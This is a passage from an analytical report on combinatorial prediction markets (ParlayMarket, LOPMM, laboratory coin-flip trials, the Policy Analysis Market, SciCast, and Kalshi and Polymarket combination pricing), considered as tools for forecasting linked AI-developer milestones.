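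A model that includes only pairwise relationships can also fail to capture a cause shared by three developers. Suppose one supplier has a 25% chance of producing enough chips for A, B and C, and otherwise supplies only one of them, chosen at random. A developer succeeds if and only if it gets the chips. Each then has a 50% chance of success, and any two have a 25% chance of both succeeding, the same as if they were independent.

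ParlayMarket would find no links in the single events and pairs, so it would price "all three succeed" at 12.5%, when the true probability is 25%. It would also give a 37.5% chance to exactly two successes, which cannot happen. Trades on the three-way combination would reveal the error, but the program could adjust only its numbers for single events and pairs, which were already right. A Bayesian network could store the supplier's four possible choices and get every price right, if its designer knew about the supplier.

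### LOPMM and information from smaller combinations

The Low-Order Parlay Market Maker (LOPMM) keeps a separate book for each combination that people trade. "Low-order" means having few legs. Each book stores a block of numbers, one for each outcome of its legs, but its price also depends on the blocks of all the smaller combinations inside it. For example, the book for A and B adds A's block, B's block and a third block for whatever the first two do not account for.

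Moshrefi and colleagues illustrate this with a trader who thinks A and B each have a 70% chance of success, and that both will succeed with probability 50%. All the books start with equal probabilities. The program works from the smallest books upwards:

1. It raises A from 50% to 70%, which costs the trader $51.08 if b is $100.
2. It does the same for B at the same price.
3. The book for A and B now shows 49% for "both succeed", the product of the two new prices. Raising that to 50% costs only another $4.88.

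Prices in books that include A or B change as well. If a third developer, C, is still at 50%, the price of "A and C both succeed" rises from 25% to 35% without a trade, whereas in a separate book it would have stayed at 25%.

The storage needed depends on which combinations people trade. The LOPMM column below applies if they trade every pair of events but no larger combinations, and the network column applies if the events have a single shared cause.

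| Developers | Full distribution | Bayesian network | ParlayMarket | LOPMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 21 | 55 | 200 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 41 | 210 | 800 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 81 | 820 | 3,200 |

The amount of computation in LOPMM depends on the number of legs in the requested combination, not on the total number of events in the market. It grows as 4ᵐ for a quote on m legs and 5ᵐ for a trade, so trading a pair takes a few dozen steps and trading eight legs takes about 390,000.

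Moshrefi and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of events if traders are informed and honest and trading falls off steadily as combinations get larger. If the links between events are weak, or each event is linked to only a few others, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of events.

A trade on one event updates the prices of larger combinations that include it, but not the prices of other single events. Suppose bad news now lowers A from 70% back to 50%. Since A and B are linked, B should fall too, to 69%. The book for A and B implies 69% for B, but B's own book still shows 70%. An exact LMSR or a suitable Bayesian network would update both. The gap is small here because the link is weak. With a strong link, B's own price could be badly out of date until someone traded it.

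### Are the traders informed?

Both designs' strongest guarantees apply when traders know the relevant probabilities. Moshrefi and colleagues' most precise results assume that the true probabilities never change and that every trader reports them honestly. The first trade on each combination then sets the correct price, and later trades change nothing. Real traders disagree, make mistakes and respond to news. Some also plan ahead, and Moshrefi and colleagues acknowledge that one might find a cycle of individually valid trades that takes money from the sponsor each time it is repeated. They leave preventing this to future work.

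When Rana and colleagues included some uninformed traders in their simulations, ParlayMarket still lost less than the other designs, except one given the true probabilities, but they extrapolated the results for nine events from simulations of three to five. The proof of ParlayMarket's loss limit assumes that the events are only weakly linked and that every possible combination is traded equally. In the main simulations with nine events, 502 of the 511 contracts were combinations, and each was as likely to trade as a contract on a single event.

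When Rana and colleagues let informed traders bet only on single events, ParlayMarket went from the lowest loss among the practical designs to the highest. It lost about 0.18 per round in each market, against 0.02 to 0.06 for the others. Single-event trades give it too little information to learn how pairs of events are linked. An AI exchange would therefore need regular trading in combinations before ParlayMarket could price them well, and such trading is hard to get in a new market.

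### What the basketball replays can show

Moshrefi and colleagues replayed recorded Kalshi trades from 83 professional basketball games through LOPMM and through separate books. The separate books lost $174,050, while LOPMM gained $31 and did better in 64 of the games. These figures cover only the extra cost of offering combinations and exclude the loss on single-event markets, so the $31 is not a profit for the whole exchange.

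The comparison supports the claim that sharing information saves money, but the separate books were a weak baseline. The replay passed every trade to all the smaller combinations inside it, so one eight-leg purchase triggered trades in 247 combination books. An exchange with separate books could sell only the combination the customer requested. It could also open each book at the product of the individual prices, whereas the paper's analysis starts separate books with every outcome equally likely. The replay did not test LOPMM against such an exchange, so it cannot show how much of the $174,050 these simpler changes would have saved.

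A recorded price also gives only the probability that all the legs succeed. Moshrefi and colleagues filled in the other outcomes by multiplying the legs' current prices and rescaling the results. For a pair that nobody has traded, LOPMM starts from the same product, so the correction is small unless the recorded price is far from that product.

The larger problem is that the traders in a replay cannot react to LOPMM's prices. They chose their bets after seeing Kalshi's prices, and the replay is programmed as if each bet would have moved LOPMM's price to the recorded level. In a live market, people would buy more of whatever LOPMM priced too low and leave the rest. A replay can show how two designs account for the same sequence of prices, but not whether traders would find and exploit LOPMM's errors.

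ParlayMarket's replay has the same weakness and covers only six games on 7 March 2026. When used only to quote combinations, ParlayMarket made $113,985 by taking 3,973 of 5,436 recorded trades. It took a trade only if its quote was no higher than the price the customer had paid. The dealers who took all the trades earned $244,191. ParlayMarket's return was higher relative to its variability, but Rana and colleagues calculated that measure from only five hourly returns. The dealers won 84.5% of the trades, which suggests that most of their customers were not the informed traders described in the theory. Profits from such customers are poor evidence of what a sponsor would lose to experts.

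### From basketball to AI milestones

The 83 games had about 29,000 combination trades, or 350 per game, and each game settled within hours. The same links also recur from game to game. A team is more likely to win when its best player scores heavily, and thousands of past games show by how much. An AI milestone happens once for each developer, may take years to settle, and has few close precedents for estimating the links.

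With few trades, the starting assumptions matter more than the learning method. If A is at 60%, B is at 50%, and nobody has traded the combination, LOPMM prices it at 30%, as if the two were independent. ParlayMarket also starts with no links between events, and its estimates are less accurate if people trade only single events. Rana and colleagues estimate that about 22 rounds of informed trading would cut the initial squared error in ParlayMarket's stored numbers to a tenth. But ten developers form 45 pairs, so if each round is a single trade on one pair, at least 23 pairs would still have no trades after 22 rounds.

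A Bayesian network looks better suited to this setting because the sponsor can include a shared cause, such as chip supply, from the start. The combination then opens at 36% in the earlier example, and news about A changes B's price immediately. The sponsor may be wrong about the links, but independence is also an assumption, and probably a worse one when all the developers depend on the same chips. A market with ten developers and two milestones has only 20 events, so the sponsor can run an exact LMSR instead of an approximation.

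## Laboratory and field trials of combinatorial markets

Replaying old trades cannot show how people would respond to a new market's prices, so researchers have also tested combinatorial markets with live traders. In a laboratory, experimenters invent the events and know their true probabilities, so they can grade a joint forecast directly against them. Field trials use real questions and far more people, but a question's single outcome is weak evidence of whether its price was right.

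### Pooling clues about three linked coins

In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) tested how well small groups could forecast several linked events. Large companies had begun to run internal prediction markets, and they wanted to know whether markets still worked for complicated questions. They put Caltech undergraduates in groups of three and paid them about $35 each to forecast coin flips.

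In the simple setting, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random without revealing which. Coin X lands heads 20% of the time and coin Y 40%. Each student privately saw two, three or four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. A student who saw three heads and one tail should assign an 86% probability to coin Y, and so a 37% probability to heads on another flip. The best possible forecast would use the flips that all three students saw.

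The complex setting had three coins and eight possible combinations of heads and tails. Coin X lands heads 20% of the time, and coins Y and Z 40%. X and Y land the same way two times in three, while Z is independent of both. The link between X and Y raises the chance of three heads to 5.3%, from 3.2% if all three coins were independent. Each student saw three, five or seven flips of the whole set but did not know which coin was in which position. A lower rate of heads distinguishes X from the other two, but only the link to X distinguishes Y from Z. The students therefore had to notice a link between events, much as someone forecasting several AI developers would.

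Healy and colleagues compared four ways of pooling the students' information. The first was a double auction, the order-book design that Kalshi and Polymarket use, with a separate contract for each of the eight outcomes. The second was the pari-mutuel system used at racetracks, where bettors buy tickets and the holders of winning tickets share the pot. The third was Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which let a student change all eight probabilities in one move.

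The fourth was an iterated poll, also called the Delphi method. For five rounds, the students each stated a probability for every outcome, revising their probabilities after seeing the group's average. The logarithmic rule then paid all three students according to the final average. If that average gave 25% to the outcome that happened, up from the 12.5% that equal probabilities would give it, each student received 69 cents.

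Each group used two mechanisms, for eight periods each. Some groups used both the double auction and the poll, so a difference between those two cannot be due to one having cleverer students. Other groups used the scoring rule and the pari-mutuel system. Each mechanism ran for 32 periods in each setting.

| Mechanism | Error, simple setting | Error, complex setting | Complex periods that beat the starting forecast | Probabilities that moved the right way, out of six |
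|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0 of 32 | 3.03 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 8 of 32 | 3.69 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 1 of 23 | 3.70 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 10 of 32 | 3.97 |

The error is the distance between the group's final probabilities and the probabilities that all the private flips combined would justify. Most of the pari-mutuel figures for the complex setting cover 23 periods because nobody bet in the other nine.

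In the simple setting, the differences between mechanisms could plausibly be chance. In the complex setting, the double auction did clearly worse than both the poll and the scoring rule. The poll's lead over the scoring rule was much less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using an order book for eight linked outcomes, but weak evidence that a poll beats a combinatorial market maker. *Prediction Markets* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010), the later journal article, also concludes that the poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex.

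None of the four did well in absolute terms. Most groups would have done better to ignore their private information and use the "starting forecast" in the table, which a student could calculate from the rules of the game before seeing any flips. Groups using the poll beat that forecast in fewer than a third of the complex periods, and groups using the double auction never did.

The last column of the table shows a similar result. Private flips should change six of the eight probabilities. Moving each of the six in a random direction would get three right on average, which is close to the double auction's 3.03.

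### Why the order book fell behind

When the students had eight contracts to watch instead of one event, trades in the double auction fell from 5 a minute to 2.6. The two busiest contracts accounted for 46% of the trades, and the two quietest for 8%. Healy and colleagues blame thin trading, and found no sign that any one trader could set prices.

The students also missed easy profits. Three heads has a probability of 5.3% and three tails 32%, whatever order the coins are in, so anyone who calculated these probabilities could trade against a wrong price without private information. Yet the double auction had larger errors on these two outcomes than any other mechanism. In a market on three AI developers, the matching contracts would be "all three succeed" and "none succeeds", whose prices a sponsor would most want.

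A market scoring rule makes it easier to correct several prices at once, but the students still concentrated their trades on some outcomes. Errors were larger in periods when trading was more concentrated, and concentration explained about half of the variation in error. The scoring rule also let one careless member distort a group's forecast. If two students think an outcome has a 30% chance and a third moves it to 90% just before the period ends, the market's forecast is 90%, while a poll of the three would average 50%.

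Some students tried to mislead the others by moving the forecast away from what the information supported, then moving it back. Healy and colleagues counted 14 such students in the double auction, 12 in the pari-mutuel system, 5 under the scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Poll members all earn the same amount, based on the final average, so they gain nothing by deceiving each other.

That shared payment would be expensive in a larger group. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor pays once for the whole improvement in the forecast, however many people contribute. In the poll, the sponsor pays every member for it, so at the same stakes a poll of 100 people costs 100 times as much. Each member also has less influence in a larger poll. If 99 people answer 50% and an engineer with inside knowledge answers 90%, the average rises only to 50.4%. The others see only the average, so they cannot tell that one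 member knows more. A poll that works well for three students might waste a lone expert's knowledge, which was the problem Hanson designed his market to solve.

Subsidies may also explain part of the result. The experimenters subsidised the poll and the scoring rule by about 35 cents per student in each complex period, whereas students in the other two systems could win money only from each other. An order book might have done better if a dealer had been paid to keep offers open on every contract. The 32 periods also came from only four groups of three students, so one confused student could spoil eight periods.

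### Combinatorial markets against simple ones

Healy and colleagues gave every mechanism a way to forecast all eight outcomes. But a sponsor deciding whether to pay for a combinatorial market needs to compare it with a set of ordinary markets on single events. The team building the Policy Analysis Market, a US government project to forecast events in the Middle East, ran that comparison at Caltech.

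In *The Policy Analysis Market* (2003), Polk, Hanson and colleagues describe tests of three market designs on groups of students. The ordinary design let students trade only on single events. Two combinatorial designs also let them trade on joint events and on one event given another. One was a call market, which collects everyone's orders and matches them together instead of one by one. The other was Hanson's market maker, in what Polk and colleagues call its first implementation. Their two-page paper reports that both combinatorial designs outperformed the ordinary one, but not by how much.

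*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009), a later and fuller account by three of the four designers, compared the same three kinds of market with students who worked alone. The experimenters paid these students using a scoring rule that rewarded honest forecasts, then combined the forecasts in two different ways. This control is useful because a market is only worth running if trading produces a better forecast than asking people separately and combining their answers. In one experiment three students forecast three events, and in another six students forecast eight events, which have 256 possible combinations of outcomes.

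In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson wrote that for markets of manageable size "lab experiments have confirmed feasibility and accuracy". The evidence for feasibility is solid, since students with little training used these markets to produce complete joint forecasts. Accuracy is more doubtful, because although Hanson's scoring rule beat the double auction in Healy and colleagues' complex setting, three times out of four it failed to beat a forecast that used no private information.

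The experimenters told the students how often each coin landed heads and how the coins were linked, which made the task easier than forecasting AI milestones, since nobody can look up how one AI developer's success depends on another's. But the task was harder in that the students had only minutes in each period to do awkward probability calculations. AI forecasters could take weeks, use software and recruit people who already understand the subject.

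### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market would have been the first large public test of Hanson's design. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid the company Net Exchange to build it. Trading was due to open in September 2003, with funding until March 2005.

The contracts were to run for a year. Polk and colleagues list five subjects for each major country in the Middle East, including economic health, civil stability and military involvement with the United States. Five more contracts would cover global quantities, such as US economic output and deaths from terrorism. Traders could also propose yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would collect the data and judge each contract's final value.

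The designers expected each trader to know a narrow subject well. In their example, an expert on Jordan may have a good idea of how the monarchy's stability depends on the length of Iraqi resistance to US forces, without knowing how long that resistance will last. Such an expert needs a way to bet on one event given another, like the earlier bet on developer B given A.

This variety of bets is also why the designers called the market thin even at its planned capacity of 10,000 traders. Five subjects for each of eight countries, plus the five global ones, would make 45, and even if each could only rise or fall, there would be about 35 trillion combinations. Net Exchange chose the market maker partly because it works with any number of traders, and a new market will probably start with few.

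The Policy Analysis Market never opened. In the summer of 2003, senators denounced it as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it almost immediately. John Poindexter, the official responsible, then left his post (Healy et al.). Because the market produced no forecasts, its failure is evidence about the politics of such markets rather than their accuracy. A sponsor of markets on dangerous AI capabilities could face a similar objection, since some traders would profit if the capabilities appeared.

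### Predictalot and DAGGRE

Yahoo's Predictalot market, which opened in 2010, let basketball fans stake play-money points on almost any combination of results in the US college tournament, such as one team going further than another. Because a program cannot list every possible outcome of the tournament's 63 games, Predictalot estimated prices from a random sample of them. It showed that the public could use a combinatorial market on a far larger scale than in any laboratory trial.

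Hanson's design returned to government forecasting with DAGGRE, short for Decomposition-Based Elicitation and Aggregation. George Mason University ran it as a market on world events, with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. In *Announcing*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes DAGGRE as finally implementing the technology he had been unable to show off nine years earlier. DAGGRE priced questions with a Bayesian network and computed exact prices quickly as long as the network's links formed few loops.

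DAGGRE competed in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The ranking is poor evidence about combinatorial pricing, because the teams also differed in which forecasters they recruited and how they trained and organised them. In a fair test, similar forecasters would have answered the same questions on two versions of the site, one with links between questions and one without.

### SciCast and technology milestones

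SciCast, DAGGRE's successor, is the closest precedent for a joint market on AI milestones. It was part of ForeST, a programme in which IARPA aimed to forecast what it called "significant science and technology (S&T) milestones" by combining the judgments of many experts. Hanson's team rebuilt the software to handle ten times as many users and questions as DAGGRE. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers joined as partners, through which SciCast could reach people with relevant knowledge.

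The site opened to the public on 10 January 2014. One of its questions asked whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. The forecast that day was slightly above 50%, according to The Living Library's *Crowdsourcing forecasts on science and technology events and innovations*. The question has the same form as an AI milestone, with a named company, a capability and a deadline. A combinatorial market could link it to a question about a rival's drones or aviation rules, so that news on one would change the forecast for the other.

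Participants could write questions themselves, drafting them in a tool called Spark and then taking part in a process to get them published (URENIO, 2014). Anyone could forecast on a published question at any time and change the forecast later. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) describes how accurate forecasters earned points and a higher place on the leaderboard. They could spend the points on moving other forecasts, so they gained influence in the same way as traders who keep winning in a real-money market.

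SciCast attracted a large crowd for such specialised subjects. Industry Tap's *Creating a “Social Process” to Answer Technology and Futurism Questions* reports that more than 10,000 experts and enthusiasts had made over 80,000 predictions on hundreds of topics, an average of about eight each. The total is less informative about joint forecasting because it combines forecasts on single questions with forecasts on one question given the answer to another. A site could collect 80,000 predictions and still have almost no evidence on how most of its questions are related.

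IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events*, a one-page summary of the programme, claims that a prediction market is more accurate than individual opinions or collections of them. Whether that holds depends heavily on how recent the compared forecasts are. SciCast's participants could react to news within hours, so its latest price reflected recent events. A simple average of everyone's last forecast would include many that were months old. The market could be more accurate than that average just because it was more up to date, even if trading did nothing to combine people's knowledge. A fairer comparison would use an average of forecasts that people had all updated on the same day.

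Beating a simple average would not prove that the links helped, either. Suppose SciCast put event A at 60%, event B at 50% and both together at 36%. A forecast that used the same prices for A and B but multiplied them to get the joint probability would give 30%. The two forecasts would have the same Brier scores on A and on B, so only their scores on the joint event could differ. If the true joint probability were 36%, the multiplied forecast's expected score on that event would be worse by just 0.0036.

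At that rate, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 1,000 independent pairs of settled questions. Hundreds of questions form many thousands of pairs, but most pairs have no link worth forecasting, and pairs that share a question or depend on the same technology are not independent of each other. In the coin experiment, by contrast, Healy and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could measure the error in a joint forecast from a single period.

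Few technology questions settle quickly enough to supply such a sample, and SciCast did not last long. It lost its main IARPA funding and stopped forecasting. Its organisers expected to reopen in the autumn of 2015 with a new sponsor, but they had not done so by January 2016, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast*. The question about Amazon's drones ran until the end of 2017, so anyone who had spent points correcting that forecast in 2014 would be rewarded only if the site was still operating then.

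## How combination contracts are priced on Kalshi and Polymarket

SciCast's users staked points on linked questions. People now trade combinations for real money and in far greater numbers, but neither Kalshi nor Polymarket prices these combinations with a market maker like Hanson's. Moshrefi and colleagues explain that federal rules bar the exchanges from taking a side in any trade, so outside dealers have to take the other side of customers' trades. In a request-for-quote (RFQ) system, a customer names a combination and the dealers reply with prices.

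### From request to payment

Suppose a trader wants to bet that a basketball team and a tennis player will both win. The team trades at 60 cents and the player at 50, and the two events have nothing to do with each other, so the combination should be worth about 30 cents. Under the procedure that Kalshi documents for its dealers, the trade would go like this:

1. The trader picks the two legs. If nobody has requested this combination before, Kalshi creates a new market for it.
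2. The trader asks for 100 contracts, and Kalshi sends the request to every dealer.
3. Each interested dealer replies with two bids, one for Yes and one for No. The first dealer bids 26 cents for Yes and 67 for No. The second bids 24 and 68. Neither can see the other's bids.
4. The trader wants Yes, so they accept the higher No bid. The dealer pays 68 cents a contract and the trader pays the other 32.
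5. The dealer confirms, and Kalshi enters both orders in the combination's own order book.

In June 2026, Kalshi's *Request for Quote (RFQ)* gave dealers three seconds to confirm, and the orders followed one second later. The trader has paid $32 plus Kalshi's fee for a position worth about $30, so the dealer expects to make $2.

If both legs win, the trader collects $100. Kalshi's *Combos* explains that the combination can settle at zero as soon as one leg loses, and otherwise settles after the last leg, usually within 12 hours. The payout is the product of the legs' values, so it can fall between $0 and $1. For example, if a player never enters the game and the leg on that player settles at $0.70, a combination whose other legs all win pays $0.70.

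Polymarket's *Combos* describes a similar auction among dealers. This auction is much faster, and Polymarket's *Build a market maker integration for pricing and executing Combos* gives dealers 400 milliseconds to answer. A person can't judge how two events are related in that time, so the price has to come from a program that already contains an estimate of the relationship.

Some Polymarket dealers also have a "last look", which lets them refuse a trade after the customer has chosen their quote. Polymarket may suspend them for a few minutes if they refuse more than 15% of such trades in an hour. Kalshi's dealers can back out by not confirming the trade, but Kalshi restricts those who do so repeatedly. A quote on either exchange is therefore not quite a firm offer, and dealers have the most reason to back out when news has just made their quote wrong.

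A request may also get no answer. Kalshi warns that dealers are less likely to quote a combination if it has many parts, if its markets are inactive, or if the user builds it well before the event starts. A combination of two AI milestones with a deadline months away would often meet the last two conditions.

Outsiders see little of this process because only the dealer and the customer can see each quote. A researcher could request quotes without trading, but Kalshi limits how quickly an account can send requests and lowers that limit if few of the requests lead to an accepted quote.

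### Launches and growth

Kalshi began testing combinations in September 2025, on selected NFL games and only in its mobile app. About three months later it opened them to all users, with NFL and NBA markets, according to RotoGrinders' *Kalshi Fully Launches Combos Feature for Parlay-Style Prediction Markets*. InGame reported that early combinations could also include "Mention" markets, which pay if a speaker uses a particular word.

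Polymarket followed with combination contracts in 2026. By mid-June CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, was describing the feature as about to launch. By 19 August it was running on Polymarket's international site, and DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season* reported that it had launched on the company's US exchange. Customers there can combine two to ten sports contracts.

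Moshrefi and colleagues cite a report that combinations grew from under 3% of Kalshi's volume to about 22% in roughly six months. That is close to the share in traditional sports betting, where parlays made up about 27% of the money wagered in Illinois, New Jersey and Colorado in 2024, up to October.

Moshrefi and colleagues also counted every combination trade on Kalshi from 16 to 23 September 2026. There were 11.4 million, in 5.76 million different combinations:

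| Legs | Trades | Share of trades | Different combinations | Trades per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,823,930 | 16% | 433,523 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1,541,252 | 13% | 620,882 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1,334,216 | 12% | 666,595 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1,037,221 | 9% | 577,760 | 1.8 |
| 6–10 | 3,380,393 | 30% | 1,947,196 | 1.7 |
| 11–20 | 1,752,751 | 15% | 1,159,659 | 1.5 |
| Over 20 | 555,898 | 5% | 354,283 | 1.6 |

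The longest combination had 388 legs. But between April and June, two-leg contracts made up 96% of trades combining events within one basketball game.

The last column matters most for forecasting because it shows that the average combination traded only twice in the week. Traders may keep correcting the price of a single-event contract as news arrives, but most combinations have only one or two prices, each from one dealer at one moment. A market with eleven million trades a week can therefore produce almost no continuously updated forecasts of joint events.

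### Whether AI contracts can be legs

It is unclear from either exchange's published rules whether a combination can include an AI contract, and it is unknown whether anyone has traded one that does. Kalshi describes the eligible events as "sports, entertainment, and more", which may or may not include AI. Moshrefi and colleagues' September data cover every category on the exchange, including politics and weather, but include only the number of legs, not their subjects.

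Data exist to check whether users can combine AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi's *Get Multivariate Event Collections* and Polymarket's *Get combo markets* document live lists of the markets that users can combine. Dune, a blockchain data service, has a table that names the legs of Polymarket combinations, so anyone could search it for AI questions. The markets available to combine may change from week to week because Kalshi adds events on a rolling basis, usually close to their start. That policy suits events with a scheduled start, such as basketball games, better than an AI milestone that could happen on any day before December.

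The rules are clearer at Underdog, a fantasy sports company that also offers event contracts. Its *Culture Markets* includes "Best AI Model" among its single contracts, but its *Multi-team Prediction Picks* allows only game winners, winning margins and total scores in a multi-leg entry, which appears to rule out AI contracts.

All the price evidence on combinations therefore comes from sport, or from samples in which sport probably dominates.

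### Wide spreads and impossible prices

Rana and colleagues compared spreads in Kalshi markets of similar size, with 1,000 to 2,000 contracts outstanding. The average spread was 5.12 cents in 999 single-event markets and 11.89 cents in 549 combination markets.

The gap is larger for the shortest combinations. Of the 549 combinations, the 392 with five or more legs had an average spread of 8.6 cents. The 43 two-leg combinations, the closest match to a question about two AI developers, averaged 24.3 cents. Long combinations look cheaper to trade only because they are worth less. A combination of five legs at 50% each is worth about 3 cents, so a spread of 8.6 cents would be almost three times its value.

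Combining quotes from several dealers narrowed spreads only slightly. In the basketball and tennis example, the first dealer buys Yes at 26 cents and sells it at 33, a spread of 7 cents, and the second dealer's spread is 8 cents. Customers who take the better price on each side face a spread of 6 cents. Kalshi's combinations had an average of 4.5 quotes each, but taking the best price on each side reduced the average spread only from 12.08 to 11.89 cents. The dealer with the narrowest spread apparently tended to have the best price, or close to it, on both sides.

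Rana and colleagues also requested prices for 33 two-leg combinations, each pairing an NBA result with a tennis result. The events were close to independent, so a fair price would be near the product of the two legs' prices. All 33 quotes were higher than that. Thirteen were above the Fréchet upper bound, which is the price of the cheaper leg and the most the combination could be worth however the events were related. In the worst case, the legs cost 82 and 14 cents, so the combination was worth at most 14 cents, but the best quote was 80 cents.

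The quotes fall into two groups. Those in the first were at or above the upper bound, including six exactly at it, as if the less likely event could never happen without the other. The remaining 14 were above the product by 2.5 cents on average and never by much more than 5. Which group a quote belonged to depended largely on the tennis leg. When the player traded at 17, 42, 79 or 82 cents, all three quotes were sensible. When the player traded at 14, 15, 20, 37 or 88 cents, all three were at or above the bound. The high quotes seem to have occurred because no dealer was seriously competing for some of the tennis matches, rather than because dealers generally overestimated joint probabilities.

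Rana and colleagues argue that an RFQ system cannot offer a broad choice of combinations, informative prices and limited losses for dealers all at once. If dealers protect themselves by quoting cautiously, their quotes become poor estimates of probability, and if the exchange restricts the combinations to make the risk manageable, customers lose choice. The argument is informal, and the paper proposes its own alternative, ParlayMarket, but the tennis quotes do fit the claim about cautious quoting.

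### What customers actually pay

Traders don't have to accept an 80-cent quote for a contract worth 11 cents, so completed trades give a different picture of pricing than quotes do. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), Moshrefi, who also worked on ParlayMarket and LOPMM, studied 12,639 Kalshi trades in sports combinations between 29 April and 13 May 2026. The study used only combinations whose legs came from different games, so the legs should be nearly independent. Each leg also had between 30 minutes and four hours left to run, a period in which single-game prices closely matched how often those contracts won.

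For combinations of two to four legs, the median price was within 1% of the product of the legs' prices. Only longer combinations had a markup, which was 1% at five legs, 7% at eight, 22% at ten and 31% at eleven, though fewer than 70 trades had eleven legs. These prices exclude Kalshi's fees.

Short combinations may be fairly priced because customers can build them themselves. Suppose the basketball game finishes before the tennis match starts. Instead of buying 100 combination contracts, the trader could buy 50 contracts on the team for $30. If the team wins, the trader receives $50 and spends it on 100 contracts on the player at 50 cents each. If the player wins too, the trader collects $100. This is the same bet as the combination for $30, so a dealer who charges much more will lose informed customers.

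That method depends on the second price staying at 50 cents after the first leg wins, which it probably would not do with two AI developers. If A reached a milestone in March, traders would take it as a sign that B was close, and B's price might jump to 70 cents before anyone could buy. The $50 would then buy only 71 contracts. Because nobody can know in advance how much building the combination will cost, competition from traders who build their own would restrain dealers much less than it does in sport.

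Moshrefi also found that combinations won 2 to 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Those that cost 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those that cost 40 cents won about 30%. Moshrefi attributes the gap to a roughly flat markup that dealers add to every combination.

This is hard to reconcile with the first result. If the legs are accurately priced and independent, and short combinations cost no more than the product of their legs' prices, then a 30-cent combination should win about 30% of the time. Long combinations have a markup, but few cost as much as 30 cents, because five legs would each need a 79% chance. An alternative explanation is that the 12,639 trades depended on far fewer games, so if several popular teams lost in those two weeks, thousands of combinations would have lost with them. Customers may also tend to pick overpriced legs. The comparison with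 the legs' prices is less affected by luck, and it suggests a markup close to zero on the two-leg trades that customers accepted.

### Contradictions between separate markets

Traders can also profit from logical links between events without buying a combination contract. In combinatorial arbitrage, they buy contracts in several separate markets so that these links guarantee a profit. For example, a developer that reaches a milestone by June has also reached it by December, so the June contract should never cost more than the December one.

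Suppose the contract on A succeeding by June trades at 45 cents and the one on A succeeding by December trades at 40. A trader buys Yes on December for 40 cents and No on June for 55, spending 95 cents in total. If A succeeds by June, the December Yes pays $1. If A has not succeeded by December, the June No pays $1. If A succeeds between the two dates, both pay $1. The trader therefore makes at least 5 cents.

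Such errors have occurred on Polymarket, where the prices of all the possible outcomes of one question have sometimes added up to more than $1 or less than $1. Anyone who can sell the full set for more than $1, or buy it for less, is guaranteed a profit. Errors between questions are harder to find because someone has to notice that the questions are related and read both sets of rules. The 191,806 markets in Moshrefi and colleagues' September data form about 18 billion possible pairs.

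A visible price gap often yields no profit. If 45 and 40 cents are midpoints, buying Yes at 40 cents and No at 55 cents appears to cost 95 cents. But if each market has the 5-cent spread typical of single events on Kalshi, each purchase costs 2.5 cents more than the midpoint, so the two contracts cost $1 and the profit disappears before fees. Even when a gap survives the spread, the profit may be small, since 5 cents a contract on 200 available contracts is $10. The trader also has to place two orders, the second price can move after the first order fills, and the money stays locked up until settlement.

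An 80-cent quote for a combination can persist beside a 14-cent leg if the dealer is offering to sell at 80 cents. The quotes that Rana and colleagues collected were probably offers to sell, since they describe the prices of Kalshi's completed combination trades as offers to sell. A customer can't make money from an offer that is too high, except by becoming a dealer and undercutting it. If a dealer had instead bid 80 cents, anyone could have sold the combination, bought the 14-cent leg and kept at least 66 cents. Kalshi also lets a dealer enter zero on one side of a quote, so a dealer can ask 80 cents for the combination and decline to buy it at any price.

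Separate markets on two AI developers would not show whether the developers tend to succeed together, even with perfect arbitrage, because any price for one is consistent with any price for the other.

### Reading a joint probability from a quote

Suppose an exchange did let traders combine two AI milestones, A priced at 60 cents and B at 50. The combination would be worth 30 cents if the developers' results were independent. A dealer bids 20 cents for it and offers to sell it at 44, a spread of 24 cents, which is close to the average for two-leg combinations on Kalshi.

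If the dealer expects to profit on either side, they think the joint probability is between 20% and 44%. That puts B's chance of success, given that A succeeds, between 33% and 73%. The dealer might believe that one developer's success makes the other's less likely, or much more likely. In the earlier example, the shared chip supply raised the joint probability from 30% to 36%, a change too small to detect from a quote this wide.

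Subtracting a typical margin from the selling price would not solve the problem. The 14 sensible tennis quotes were about 2.5 cents above the product, but those dealers knew the events were practically unrelated. A dealer who doesn't know how two AI developers are linked has to charge extra in case the estimate is wrong or the customer knows more. An offer at 40 cents could mean the dealer expects the developers to succeed together, or is only being careful.

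A completed trade at exactly 30 cents would also be ambiguous. Dealers price cross-game sports combinations at roughly the product of the legs' prices, which is correct because separate games are largely independent. A program that multiplied the prices for AI developers in the same way would produce 30 cents whether or not the developers were independent.

The dealer's bid is more informative. A dealer who pays 36 cents for the combination loses money on average if the developers' chances of success are independent, so the bid is evidence that the dealer thinks they are positively linked. It implies that B has at least a 60% chance if A succeeds, compared with 50% overall. With 5-cent spreads on both legs, the product of the leg prices could be anywhere from about 27 to 33 cents. A bid above 33 cents would therefore suggest that the developers tend to succeed together, and an offer to sell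 below 27 cents would suggest the opposite.

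## What traded AI markets say about several developers at once

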